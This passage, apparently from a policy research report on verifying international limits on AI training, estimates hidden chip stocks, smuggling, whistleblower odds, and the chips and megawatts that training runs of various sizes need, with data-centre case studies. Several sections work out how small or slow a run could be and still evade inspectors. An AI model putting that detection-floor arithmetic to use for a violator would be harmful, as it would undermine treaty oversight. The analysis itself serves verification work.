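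Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give remote sensing an even smaller role. They describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They list satellite images and open-source research as "less robust" supplements to these layers. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, but that cheats could probably get around the three technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation.

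A power meter in a declared data centre gives no reading from an undeclared one. On this view, finding hidden clusters therefore depends mostly on counting the world's chips and getting people to talk.

### How a chip account works

To estimate hidden capacity, inspectors start with all the chips ever made and subtract those that have been scrapped or that they have traced to an owner and a site. The remainder is an upper limit. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the untraced chips will be in ordinary places that nobody has checked yet.

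Epoch AI's ownership data come close to a public version of this account, but they trace chips only to owners, not to sites. Koopmanschap and Barten took from these data a total of 20.2 million chips made by the end of 2025, including 15.7 million with a named owner. These figures must be in H100e, which Epoch AI calculates at 8-bit speed, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud and internet companies own 71% of the total, or about 14.3 million. Adding 550,000 for xAI and about 850,000 for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, gives 15.7 million.

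Converting the remainder to megawatts takes one more figure. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips behind some 15 million H100e would draw over 10,000 MW by themselves. A whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips, so the average is about 1.3 kilowatts of facility power per H100e. (The 0.7 kilowatts for Colossus 2 was a minimum for one new site.)

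| Line of the account, end of 2025 | H100e | Facility power at 1.3 kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | 20.2 million | 26,000 MW |
| Chips with a named owner | 15.7 million | 20,000 MW |
| Chips that Chinese buyers acquired legally | 1.1 million | 1,500 MW |
| Chips with other owners | 3.4 million | 4,400 MW |
| Koopmanschap and Barten's guess at what further tracing would leave | About 1 million | 1,300 MW |

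Like Plan A's missing chips, a million H100e would have to be spread out to stay hidden. They could fill a hundred sites of 13 MW or a thousand of 1.3 MW. Chip accounting can't show which, but it does put an upper limit on the total, which imagery can't do.

Whether an account of chips can be accurate enough depends on the size of the training run the treaty needs to rule out. A 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs 290,000 H100e, or 1.4% of all the chips made by the end of 2025, and a careful account might be accurate enough to rule out a hidden cluster of that size. A run of 10^24 FLOP over the same period needs only 290 H100e, so the account would have to be accurate to within one part in 70,000. That seems hopeless for goods that pass through distributors and server assemblers in many countries.

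Public estimates are much less accurate than that. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales from revenue and average prices rather than by tracking individual chips, then divides them among customers using Nvidia's remarks to investors, analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its ranges span a factor of about two. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the total, or at least 12 million H100e, so an error of five percentage points in the big companies' share of them would change the remainder by 600,000 H100e. The total also leaves out smaller chip designers and Nvidia's unsold stock, and it includes chips that owners have scrapped. Inspectors with serial numbers and access to the factories would get much more accurate counts.

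The figures also go out of date quickly. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total kept pace, it would have reached about 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026, and the amount listed under other owners would have doubled to nearly 7 million, even if no one hid any more chips.

### Why unattributed chips are mostly not hidden

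Most of the 3.4 million H100e with other owners probably belong to companies that advertise them. Epoch AI thinks dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the Nvidia chips in this group. National AI projects, in countries such as Canada and France, accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Tesla told investors it had 120,000 H100e for training. Epoch AI puts these owners in one category because it has no full breakdown. An inspector could start by telephoning most of them. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of a million, which is a judgement rather than a count, allows for this.

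Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is or who uses it. Epoch AI's map of large sites covered only about 15% of the world's computing power, so most chips with a known owner had no known address. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from other owners. A government that meant to cheat could use chips recorded under a respectable company's name.

An American inspector in China would therefore start with a ceiling equal to the whole Chinese stock and could lower it only as visits confirmed where the chips were. That stock was 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e, of which 1.1 million came from legal sources and 290,000 to 1.6 million were smuggled.

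China's AI computing power is also becoming harder to count. During 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as its largest source, at least by rated speed. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei's chips and calls its error ranges for the number of these chips "relatively unprincipled". The narrow supply chain makes chips much easier to trace when a rival buys them abroad, but it helps much less when the rival makes its own and keeps inspectors out of the factory.

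### Smuggled chips and chips from before an agreement

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the hardware at the company's sites. Epoch AI converts the missing 50,000 to about 111,000 H100e, enough for a 10^27 FLOP run in about nine months. Comparing imports with inventory exposed the gap but couldn't show where the chips had gone, and nobody has proved that they went to China.

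Investigators probably miss most smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e assumes that investigators had detected about a quarter of the smuggling, though the true share could be from 10% to 80%. Epoch AI based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in six months of government records. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth, nearly 200 times as much.

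Other estimates give some support for this scale of smuggling. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024, and Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000. These estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS. Customs data are a more independent check, and according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, they suggest that China has about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022. Legal purchases and the median smuggling estimate together come to about 9%. However, the two percentages cover different periods, and smugglers misreport shipments to customs.

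Treaty partners have to trust each other's first declarations of chips made before an agreement, which is the difficulty Friedman found in Plan A. Once counting begins, fast growth in production makes these uncounted chips a smaller share of the total. The chips made by the end of 2025 were perhaps half the world's total nine months later. But every year of delay before the count begins multiplies the uncounted stock by about 2.5. Scher and Thiergart include tracking existing chips among the jobs that governments need to start early.

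### What staff could reveal

An informant can supply the address that the account lacks. In the invented region of 100,000 buildings, a building flagged by the analyst's method had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding the cluster. A building named by an informant who is right only one time in ten would be more than 100 times as likely to hold it.

Baker and colleagues propose narrow, private channels for staff to report violations without going to the press. They also discuss rewards for reporting and ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. Interviewers would look for inconsistencies in staff's accounts. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could abuse them. If a country refused to cooperate, its partners could presume it had broken the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

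Scher and Thiergart call whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective". Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Their caution seems right, since neither paper's summary gives a success rate for any past programme. Baker and colleagues also limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they provide no evidence about a cluster of 290 chips.

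People in the chip-smuggling trade have talked to reporters. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of banned chips in China and made direct contact with 25 of them, and the *New York Times* spoke to 11. But these traders wanted customers, and selling the chips isn't illegal in China. Epoch AI notes that journalists find it harder to learn about schemes that a buyer runs entirely in-house. A secret government project would be more like those schemes, and its staff might stay silent because they believed they were protecting their country or feared prison.

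Loyalty and fear also weaken several layers at once. Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent. If whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence each missed 30% of hidden projects independently, fewer than 3% of projects would escape all three. But a government that hires only people it trusts makes whistleblowers rarer, interviews less revealing and spies harder to recruit. In the worst case, all three would miss the same 30% of projects.

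Koopmanschap and Barten object that small sites employ fewer people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. A site with 200 staff that finishes a run in one year has an 87% chance of being reported. A site with 20 staff and a tenth of the computing power has the same chance, because it needs ten years for the same run. The small site may even be more likely to be reported, since it needs fewer guards and electricians but perhaps not fewer researchers.

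That protection disappears if the run needs much less compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, the site with 20 staff would finish in a year, and its chance of exposure would fall to 18%. If the staff were so loyal or frightened that each had a 0.1% chance per year of reporting the site, the chance of exposure would be 2%.

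## From training compute to chips and megawatts

All three views depend on how much equipment a forbidden run needs. The estimates of facility power so far range from 0.7 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100e, depending on the site and its mix of chips. A site full of actual H100s draws more, about 2 kilowatts per chip. Two formulas explain the difference and give the number of chips and megawatts a training run of any size needs.

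### How many chips a run needs

Each chip in a training run contributes its peak speed, times its utilisation, times the number of seconds it works. Dividing the size of the run by this contribution gives the number of chips:

*Chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds)*

A training run of 10^24 FLOP that lasts 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) needs about 325 H100s at 40% utilisation. Each H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so at that utilisation it sustains about 396 trillion FLOP/s and performs 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP over the 90 days. A run ten times as large would need ten times as many chips to finish in the same period.

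The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, which is easy to misread. Nvidia lists the version of the H100 that goes into large servers at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit and 3,958 trillion in 8-bit. Both numbers assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs don't use sparsity, which halves the usable speeds to 989 trillion and 1,979 trillion. The 1,979 figure is therefore both the advertised 16-bit speed and the usable 8-bit speed.

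*AI Sovereignty and National Power*, a simulation of how much computing power countries command, rates each H100 at 4,000 trillion FLOP/s. That is roughly the chip's 8-bit speed with sparsity, and four times what a 16-bit training run can use. The simulation later reduces this figure heavily to account for idle time and slow memory, but an analyst who used it without those reductions would look for about 80 chips when the run needs 325.

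Utilisation of 40% is somewhat optimistic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for ordinary training on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower memory and links. At 15%, the 10^24 FLOP run would need about 870 chips.

### From chips to facility power

The second formula adds everything else in the building:

*Facility power = chips × server power per chip × IT overhead × PUE*

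Server power per chip is the chip's own draw plus its share of the ordinary processors, memory and network cards in the same server. IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, such as the switches that connect them. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for all chips, after consulting experts and checking one of Nvidia's reference designs.

Epoch AI uses PUE at peak load, which it sets by default to 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other owners. Peak PUE is normally a little above the yearly average because cooling equipment uses the most power on hot days. Google's yearly average was 1.09 in 2025. The Uptime Institute reports an average of 1.44 for data centres of at least 30 MW, so 1.4 may be slightly low for an ordinary operator.

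*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 MW including servers and switches, or 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip. Dividing by 1.14 gives 1.32 kilowatts of server power per H100. Multiplying the 1.5 kilowatts by a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 gives 1.8 to 2.1 kilowatts of facility power per H100.

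The table applies both formulas to 90-day runs at 40% utilisation. The last two rows use Nvidia's B200, a widely used successor to the H100. Nvidia rates each B200 in its GB200 servers at 2,500 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit without sparsity and twice that in 8-bit, with a power draw of up to 1,200 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to get IT power for these servers.

| Size of run | Chip and number format | Chips | Facility power |
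|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | H100, 16-bit | 325 | 0.6–0.7 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | H100, 16-bit | 3,250 | 6–7 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | H100, 16-bit | 32,500 | 59–68 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | H100, 16-bit | 325,000 | 590–680 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | H100, 8-bit | 16,250 | 29–34 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | B200, 16-bit | 12,900 | 32–38 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | B200, 8-bit | 6,400 | 16–19 MW |

The thresholds in the draft bans range from 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to a site that uses as much electricity as about 500 American homes, to 10^27 FLOP, which corresponds to a site that uses as much as half a million homes do.

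In theory, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic halves the number of chips needed. Epoch AI thinks most frontier runs have already switched, so the 16-bit rows probably overstate what a skilled developer needs today. The real saving may be smaller, because the chip calculates twice as fast but its memory and its links to other chips don't speed up to match, so it may be idle more of the time. Even so, an 8-bit run that breaks MIRI's limit could need only about half the hardware, and inspectors would then have to find a site about half the size.

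The B200 does about 2.5 times as much work as an H100 and draws about 40% more power across the whole site, so the power needed for the same amount of computing falls by nearly half. Older and Chinese chips generally need more power than the H100 for the same work. Chip names can also cause errors in estimates of cluster size. A "GB200" is a pair of B200s with a CPU, and one GB200 NVL72 server contains 36 of these pairs, or 72 GPUs. Epoch AI has found that when industry sources report 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips, they usually mean 50,000 B200s. Reading that figure as 50,000 pairs would double the estimated size of the cluster.

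According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI disclosed 1,900 MW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e. If the disclosed power covers whole sites, that is 1.1 kW per H100e, within the range of 1.0 to 1.2 kW implied by the B200 rows. But Epoch AI estimated the number of chips partly from the power, so the agreement shows only that the two conversions are consistent and doesn't independently confirm either one.

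PUE affects the power estimate less than any other input. Raising PUE from 1.2 to 1.4 increases the estimate by 17%, whereas changing the number format or the chip can halve it, and a drop in utilisation from 40% to 15% raises it 2.7-fold. An inspector who wants a better estimate should therefore find out which chips a site has before looking into its cooling.

### Why 100,000 H100s can mean 70 MW or 200 MW

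Published power figures for a cluster of 100,000 H100s differ by a factor of about three, mostly because some cover more of the site than others.

| What the figure covers | Power for 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| The chips alone, at 700 watts each | 70 MW |
| Complete servers | 130 MW |
| Servers and network (IT power) | 150 MW |
| Whole site, PUE of 1.2 | 180 MW |
| Whole site, PUE of 1.4 | 210 MW |

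Teague and colleagues also give 200 MW, but for a different reason. They allow for a cluster built with denser chips, such as the H200 or B200, and add nothing for cooling because they were studying data centres on the seabed, where seawater removes most of the heat. Microsoft's experimental underwater capsule used only 3% of its power for cooling. On land, the same 200 MW of IT power would need 240 to 280 MW at the grid connection.

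Koopmanschap and Barten's 100 MW is lower than the figures for whole sites because it describes 100,000 H100e, which could be about 40,000 B200s. At Colossus 2's 0.7 kilowatts per H100e, a whole site with 100,000 H100e would draw 70 MW. The chips alone in a cluster of 100,000 H100s also draw 70 MW, but this is a coincidence, and neither figure confirms the other.

An observer usually has to work the other way, from power to chips. Suppose a site has a facility power of 200 MW. Dividing by the PUE leaves 143 to 167 MW for computing. That is enough for 95,000 to 111,000 H100s, or for 68,000 to 80,000 B200s, which do the work of 173,000 to 202,000 H100s. An observer who knows the exact power but not the chip type is therefore still unsure by a factor of two how large a model the site could train.

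These figures are for capacity, and actual draw is usually lower. *AI Sovereignty and National Power* assumes that AI servers average 80% of full power during training and 40% when running finished models. On that assumption, a 60 MW site would draw a little under 50 MW during a training run. An analyst who mistook that draw for the site's capacity would undercount the chips by about a fifth.

### The largest run a site could finish unseen

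Turning the formulas round answers the question that matters most to an inspector, which is how large a run could take place at a site just too small to find:

*Largest hidden run = detection floor × seconds × FLOP per joule*

A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second. An H100 that sustains 396 trillion FLOP/s and accounts for 1,800 to 2,100 watts of facility power performs about 190 to 220 billion FLOP per joule. A 10 MW site uses 7.8 × 10^13 joules in 90 days, so the largest training run it could complete in that time is 1.5 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

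The largest training run that inspectors could miss grows in proportion to the power of the smallest site they can reliably find. If they can find every site of 1 MW or more, they could miss a 90-day run on H100s of up to about 1.5 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still above MIRI's limit. If they can find only sites of 100 MW or more, they could miss a run of up to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

It also scales with the efficiency of the chips. A 10 MW site of B200s training in 8-bit arithmetic could reach 5 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP in the same 90 days, or 2.2 to 2.5 × 10^26 in a full year. So even if inspectors can find anything above 10 MW, the largest run that could stay hidden varies by a factor of about 17. A detection threshold in megawatts is therefore useful for enforcing a treaty only when it comes with assumptions about the chips and the time available.

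A detection floor of 10 MW leaves a comfortable margin for enforcing a ban at 10^27 FLOP, even under the less favourable assumptions. It is too high for a ban at 10^25 FLOP under any of the assumptions. To enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to find sites as small as 0.6 MW if the violator trained on H100s for 90 days. A violator training on B200s for a year with 8-bit arithmetic would need only 16 chips, which draw 40 to 46 kW.

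The registration limit in MIRI's draft is lower still, at 16 H100 equivalents (H100e). Sixteen H100s draw about 30 kilowatts of facility power, as much as 24 American homes. They fit in two eight-chip servers, which take up half of a standard cabinet, and would pass the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. Because the limit is set in H100e, it allows only six B200s without registration, and these draw 15 to 18 kilowatts. With each better generation of chips, the smallest cluster that owners must register draws less power.

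### Trading time for power

A developer willing to wait can use fewer chips. On H100s in 16-bit, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 9,750 chips and 18 to 20 MW to finish in 30 days. Over a year it takes 800 chips and about 1.5 MW. Over three years it takes 270 chips and 0.5 MW, a smaller site than a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs. Total electricity use is much the same in each case, around 14,000 megawatt-hours, but a slower run draws less power at any moment, which makes it harder to notice.

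The same trade lets inspectors measure a violation in chip-hours. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, which would cost $1 million to $2 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which a declared data centre would account for enough of its chips' work that the unexplained hours would be too few for a forbidden run. A declared site with 100,000 H100s uses 700,000 chip-hours in seven hours. To rule out one run of that size over 90 days, the site would need records accounting for all but about 0.3% of its chip-hours.

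Developers have kept their training runs fairly short. *AI Sovereignty and National Power* analyses Epoch AI's data on notable models and finds 13 models from 2025 with a known training time. The median was 1,572 hours, or about 65 days, and the longest run took 135 days. The longest run in the 2023 data took 272 days. The sample is small because many developers don't publish training times, but it contains no run as long as a year.

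Hardware failures are unlikely to be the main reason. Teague and colleagues cite the training of Meta's Llama 3, in which a cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, or one per 51,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, a cluster of 325,000 chips would stop every nine minutes, while one of 325 would run for six days between interruptions. A slow run on a small cluster would have about as many failures in total as a fast run on a big one, but much more time to recover from each. Over several years, though, broken chips would also have to be replaced, which might be difficult under a treaty.

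A stronger reason to keep runs short is that training methods improve during a run. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and that a project has a fixed cluster, a fixed deadline, and no way to change its methods once a run starts. The value of a run lasting L years is then proportional to L × 3^(−L). The first factor rises with L because the chips work for longer, and the second falls because a longer run has to start earlier, with older methods. The best length is about 11 months. A two-year run would achieve only two-thirds as much by the deadline.

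The calculation exaggerates the penalty, since developers can adopt some improvements partway through a run. A successful treaty could also make slow runs more attractive. By the same calculation, if restrictions on research reduced the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the best length would rise to about two and a half years, and if they stopped progress altogether, a longer run would always be better. Commercial runs have to finish before a competitor's, a pressure that a pause would remove. The longest run in 2025, at 135 days, is therefore a poor guide to how long a violator would wait.

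A longer project is more likely to be discovered, because staff have more time to leak information and inspectors have more time to find the cluster. A government that wants a model to gain an advantage over a rival may also have little use for it three years late. Both are reasons to use a larger, faster cluster, but neither sets a firm limit on the project's length, whereas a chip's data sheet does give a maximum speed.

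### The rest of a project's compute

The calculations so far cover only the final training run, which produces the finished model. Before that run, developers use the same kinds of chips to run smaller-scale experiments, generate synthetic training data, and train models they never release.

Denain and Wu estimate how much of this research and development spending goes to final runs. For OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6% of about $5 billion. It was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public. The error bars are wide, and MiniMax's figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Leaving out MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, but this understates the true figure because the total still includes research spending on those models.

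These are shares of spending, so they are also roughly shares of chip time. The final run's share of operations is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often, between jobs or while researchers fix errors. Chip time is the better measure for an inspector, since an idle chip still takes up space and uses some power.

If a hidden project had to do all this work itself, on the chips that would complete the final run in 90 days, the whole project would take about 13 months at MiniMax's ratio, two years at Z.ai's and two years and seven months at OpenAI's. To finish everything in 90 days, it would need four to ten times as many chips, so a project with a final run of 10^25 FLOP would need 26 to 70 MW instead of 6 or 7.

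That would help inspectors, but a violator may not have to repeat the experiments. Denain and Wu argue that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Their evidence is limited. MiniMax, which was behind the frontier, spent a larger share of its budget on final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai spent about the same share as OpenAI. A government that signed a treaty after its own companies had done years of frontier research would already know which methods worked, which would put it ahead of both MiniMax and Z.ai. It may need little more compute than the final run itself.

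Reinforcement learning also raises the number of chips needed, because the model has to produce many attempts at a task before it can learn from them, and producing text uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, which both ranges include, each FLOP takes four times as much chip time as at 40%. If half the operations in a run of 10^25 FLOP were reinforcement learning, the run would need about 8,100 H100s for 90 days, instead of 3,250, and 15 to 17 MW of capacity. A limit based only on FLOP would apply equally to both runs, even though the one with reinforcement learning would be easier to find.

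Developers also need compute to run their finished models, and the share this takes differs a lot between companies. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Press reports suggest that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers that year, though Epoch AI calls its breakdown somewhat speculative. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and, by estimate, less than a third on serving customers.

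If a tenth of OpenAI's research compute still went to final runs in 2025, those runs used only about 5% of all its compute that year. But a single 90-day run that used a tenth of a year's research compute would occupy about 40% of the research chips while it was under way.

A developer can therefore have far more chips than its training runs require, and the two don't have to grow together. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though the industry kept building data centres. It expects training runs to start growing again, partly because there is so much spare capacity. Inspectors who looked only at past runs would underestimate how much compute a developer could put into one model if it used all its existing chips.

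A hidden project would not need chips on that scale because it would have no paying customers to serve. It would still have to run the model to use it, whether for research, weapons design or spying. The chips that trained the model could do that work after training, but the site would then keep drawing power and giving off heat. Inspectors who missed the site during the 90 days of training would have more time to find it, though by then the model would already exist.

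## What known clusters draw and how much ground they cover

The largest AI data centres now have more than 1,000 MW of IT power each, and owners have published enough about a few of them to check the conversion from chips to megawatts. Epoch AI's catalogue has grown from 13 sites in late 2025 to 99. Together these sites have 15,700 MW of IT power and 20,400 MW of facility power, for an average PUE of 1.3. Their facility power is nearly twice New York City's peak demand of about 11,000 MW. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the catalogue covered about 46% of the world's AI computing power in early December 2026, though the share could be from 30% to 79%.

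### Seven operating sites

All seven sites in the table are running, and five are still growing. The H100e figures compare chips by their 8-bit speed. The facility power figures assume Epoch AI's default PUEs, with Meta and Microsoft at 1.2 like Google and Amazon. Abilene's figure instead uses Epoch AI's separate estimate of its buildings' facility power.

| Site and chip owner | IT power | Facility power | H100e | Planned IT power |
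|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,740 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 1,240 MW | 818,000 | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,180 MW | 1,019,000 | Complete |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 676 MW | 810 MW | 770,000 | 1,022 MW in 2028 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 760 MW | 769,000 | Complete |
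| Omaha, Nebraska (Google) | 237 MW | 280 MW | 199,000 | 395 MW in 2028 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 MW | 240 MW | 81,000 | 351 MW in 2028 |

The evidence is best for Colossus 2. SpaceX had to describe the site in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* explains that the filing gives both chips and megawatts for each phase, and that the cooling equipment and gas turbines visible from above fit those numbers. The filing accounts for 946 MW. Epoch AI added the other 300 MW in November 2026, which made Colossus 2 the largest site, ahead of New Carlisle.

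Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assumes the last two have been running since 1 November, based on roughly how long earlier buildings took to finish. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* similarly assumes that a building starts running about five months after it gets its roof. The head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running at New Carlisle in October 2025, which fits the seven buildings Epoch AI had counted by then.

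Prometheus consists of ordinary data centres, rented halls and weatherproof tents. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, infrared drone video in August showed four more tents giving off heat, which brought the running total to 471 MW. The remaining 205 MW is an estimate based on the schedules of two gas power plants. Each tent holds about 29,000 H100 equivalents and draws 26 MW of IT power.

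Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* combines satellite and drone images with what Microsoft has disclosed about its chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses images and an air permit that describes the cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses water vapour above the cooling towers, and the coloured smears that moving fan blades leave in satellite images, to infer that buildings are running. It also allows for empty racks, since only about 76% of the racks in the surrounding development zone are reportedly in use.

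These figures are capacities, and the sites draw 60% to 80% of them on average. Several companies may also share a site, so even the largest site in the table may not represent a single training run.

Colossus 1, the older Memphis site, had 100,000 H100e in September 2024, which made it one of the largest clusters in the world. Colossus 2 has nearly 15 times as many, so the record size has doubled about every seven months.

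Power per H100e varies with the chips. The four sites that use Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200 and the later B300) draw 0.8 to 0.9 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 at the Google and Amazon sites and 2.1 at Huawei's. With cooling and losses, Colossus 2 needs 1.0 to 1.2 kilowatts per H100e. Its earlier description as a site of at least 1,000 MW implied a minimum of 0.7. On chips like those at Colossus 2, the 3 million H100e missing from Plan A's inventory would draw 3,000 to 3,500 MW, instead of 2,100.

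A building's power can be a poor guide to its computing speed. The three buildings at Omaha each have 79 MW of IT power, but the first, which opened in 2024, holds about 40,000 H100e, while the third, which opened in 2026, holds about 111,000. Epoch AI expects a fifth building with the same power to hold about 400,000 in 2028.

### How uncertain the figures are

Epoch AI estimated the power of the Abilene buildings from six sources, including company statements, the cooling equipment and the number of chips. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. For the whole site, the range is 1,110 to 1,520 MW, a difference of about 410 MW, which is more than most data centres draw.

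At Abilene's ratio of power to chips, that gap corresponds to about 350,000 H100e. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the size *A Narrow Path* would ban, needs 325,000 H100s for 90 days. So an analyst with only power estimates could overlook enough chips for that run at a known site. Inspectors with access to the building could count the racks, which is one reason declared sites matter so much in the draft treaties.

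Most sites have fewer sources than Abilene. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* states that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 100 MW would therefore usually have an IT power between 71 and 140 MW.

Estimates of H100e are less certain still. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a November 2026 revision to the estimates for another Huawei site, at Wuhu. Epoch AI lowered its power estimate by 1%, from 199 to 197 MW, but cut its computing speed estimate from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after revising the mix of chips.

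### Checking the formula at Abilene

Crusoe (2025), the company that built Abilene, designed each building for up to 50,000 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's own count works out at 50,400 per building, or exactly 700 racks of 72. The first building uses B200s, and with their power and overhead multiplier the formula gives

*50,400 × 1.2 kW × 1.74 = 105 MW of IT power*

Crusoe reported 103 MW per building, and Oracle's 618 MW for six buildings works out to the same figure. The formula overestimates this by 2%, which is very accurate for a calculation from data sheets. Multiplying the formula's result by a PUE of 1.4 gives 147 MW of facility power, which matches the estimate Epoch AI chose. This match is weaker evidence because at least one of Epoch AI's six estimates was itself based on the chips.

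Colossus 2 gives a similar result. SpaceX reported about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW for the site's first phase. Epoch AI interprets the 210 MW as covering only the servers, which brings the total to 239 MW with the network and other computing equipment. The formula gives 230 MW.

These checks suggest that estimating a cluster's power draw from its chips is fairly reliable, at least when the chip is known. They don't help with working out the chips from the power at a site like Wuhu.

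### What published training runs needed

The largest known training runs used less compute than these sites could supply. *Power & grid demand*, a page that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest run on record, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *AI Sovereignty and National Power* gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP as the largest run of 2024 in its sample, which matches Meta's figure for Llama 3.1. The table converts these totals into the number of H100s and the power that a 90-day run would need at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. The power figures are calculated, and the real runs took different lengths of time.

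| Model | Training compute, in FLOP | H100s for 90 days | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 163,000 | 300–340 MW |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 4.0 × 10^26 | 129,000 | 235–270 MW |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 3.2 × 10^26 | 103,000 | 185–215 MW |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 6.3 × 10^25 | 20,500 | 37–43 MW |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 12,300 | 22–26 MW |
| Median notable model of 2025 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1,300 | 2.4–2.8 MW |

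The hardware is known for some of these training runs. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s would have needed 30 to 34 MW of facility power. xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus 1. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the first 100,000 H100s there at 139 MW of IT power, 7% less than the 150 MW that Teague and colleagues estimated for a cluster of that size. Those chips would have taken about 93 days to train Grok 3 at 40% utilisation, and xAI had five months between switching them on and releasing the model.

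Abilene could repeat the Grok 4 run in about two weeks, and Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 20 days. The bottom row matters more for a detection regime. Half of the notable 2025 models with known training compute used no more than 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so a site of under 3 MW could have trained any of them in 90 days. Many of those runs would have exceeded MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

### How much ground they cover

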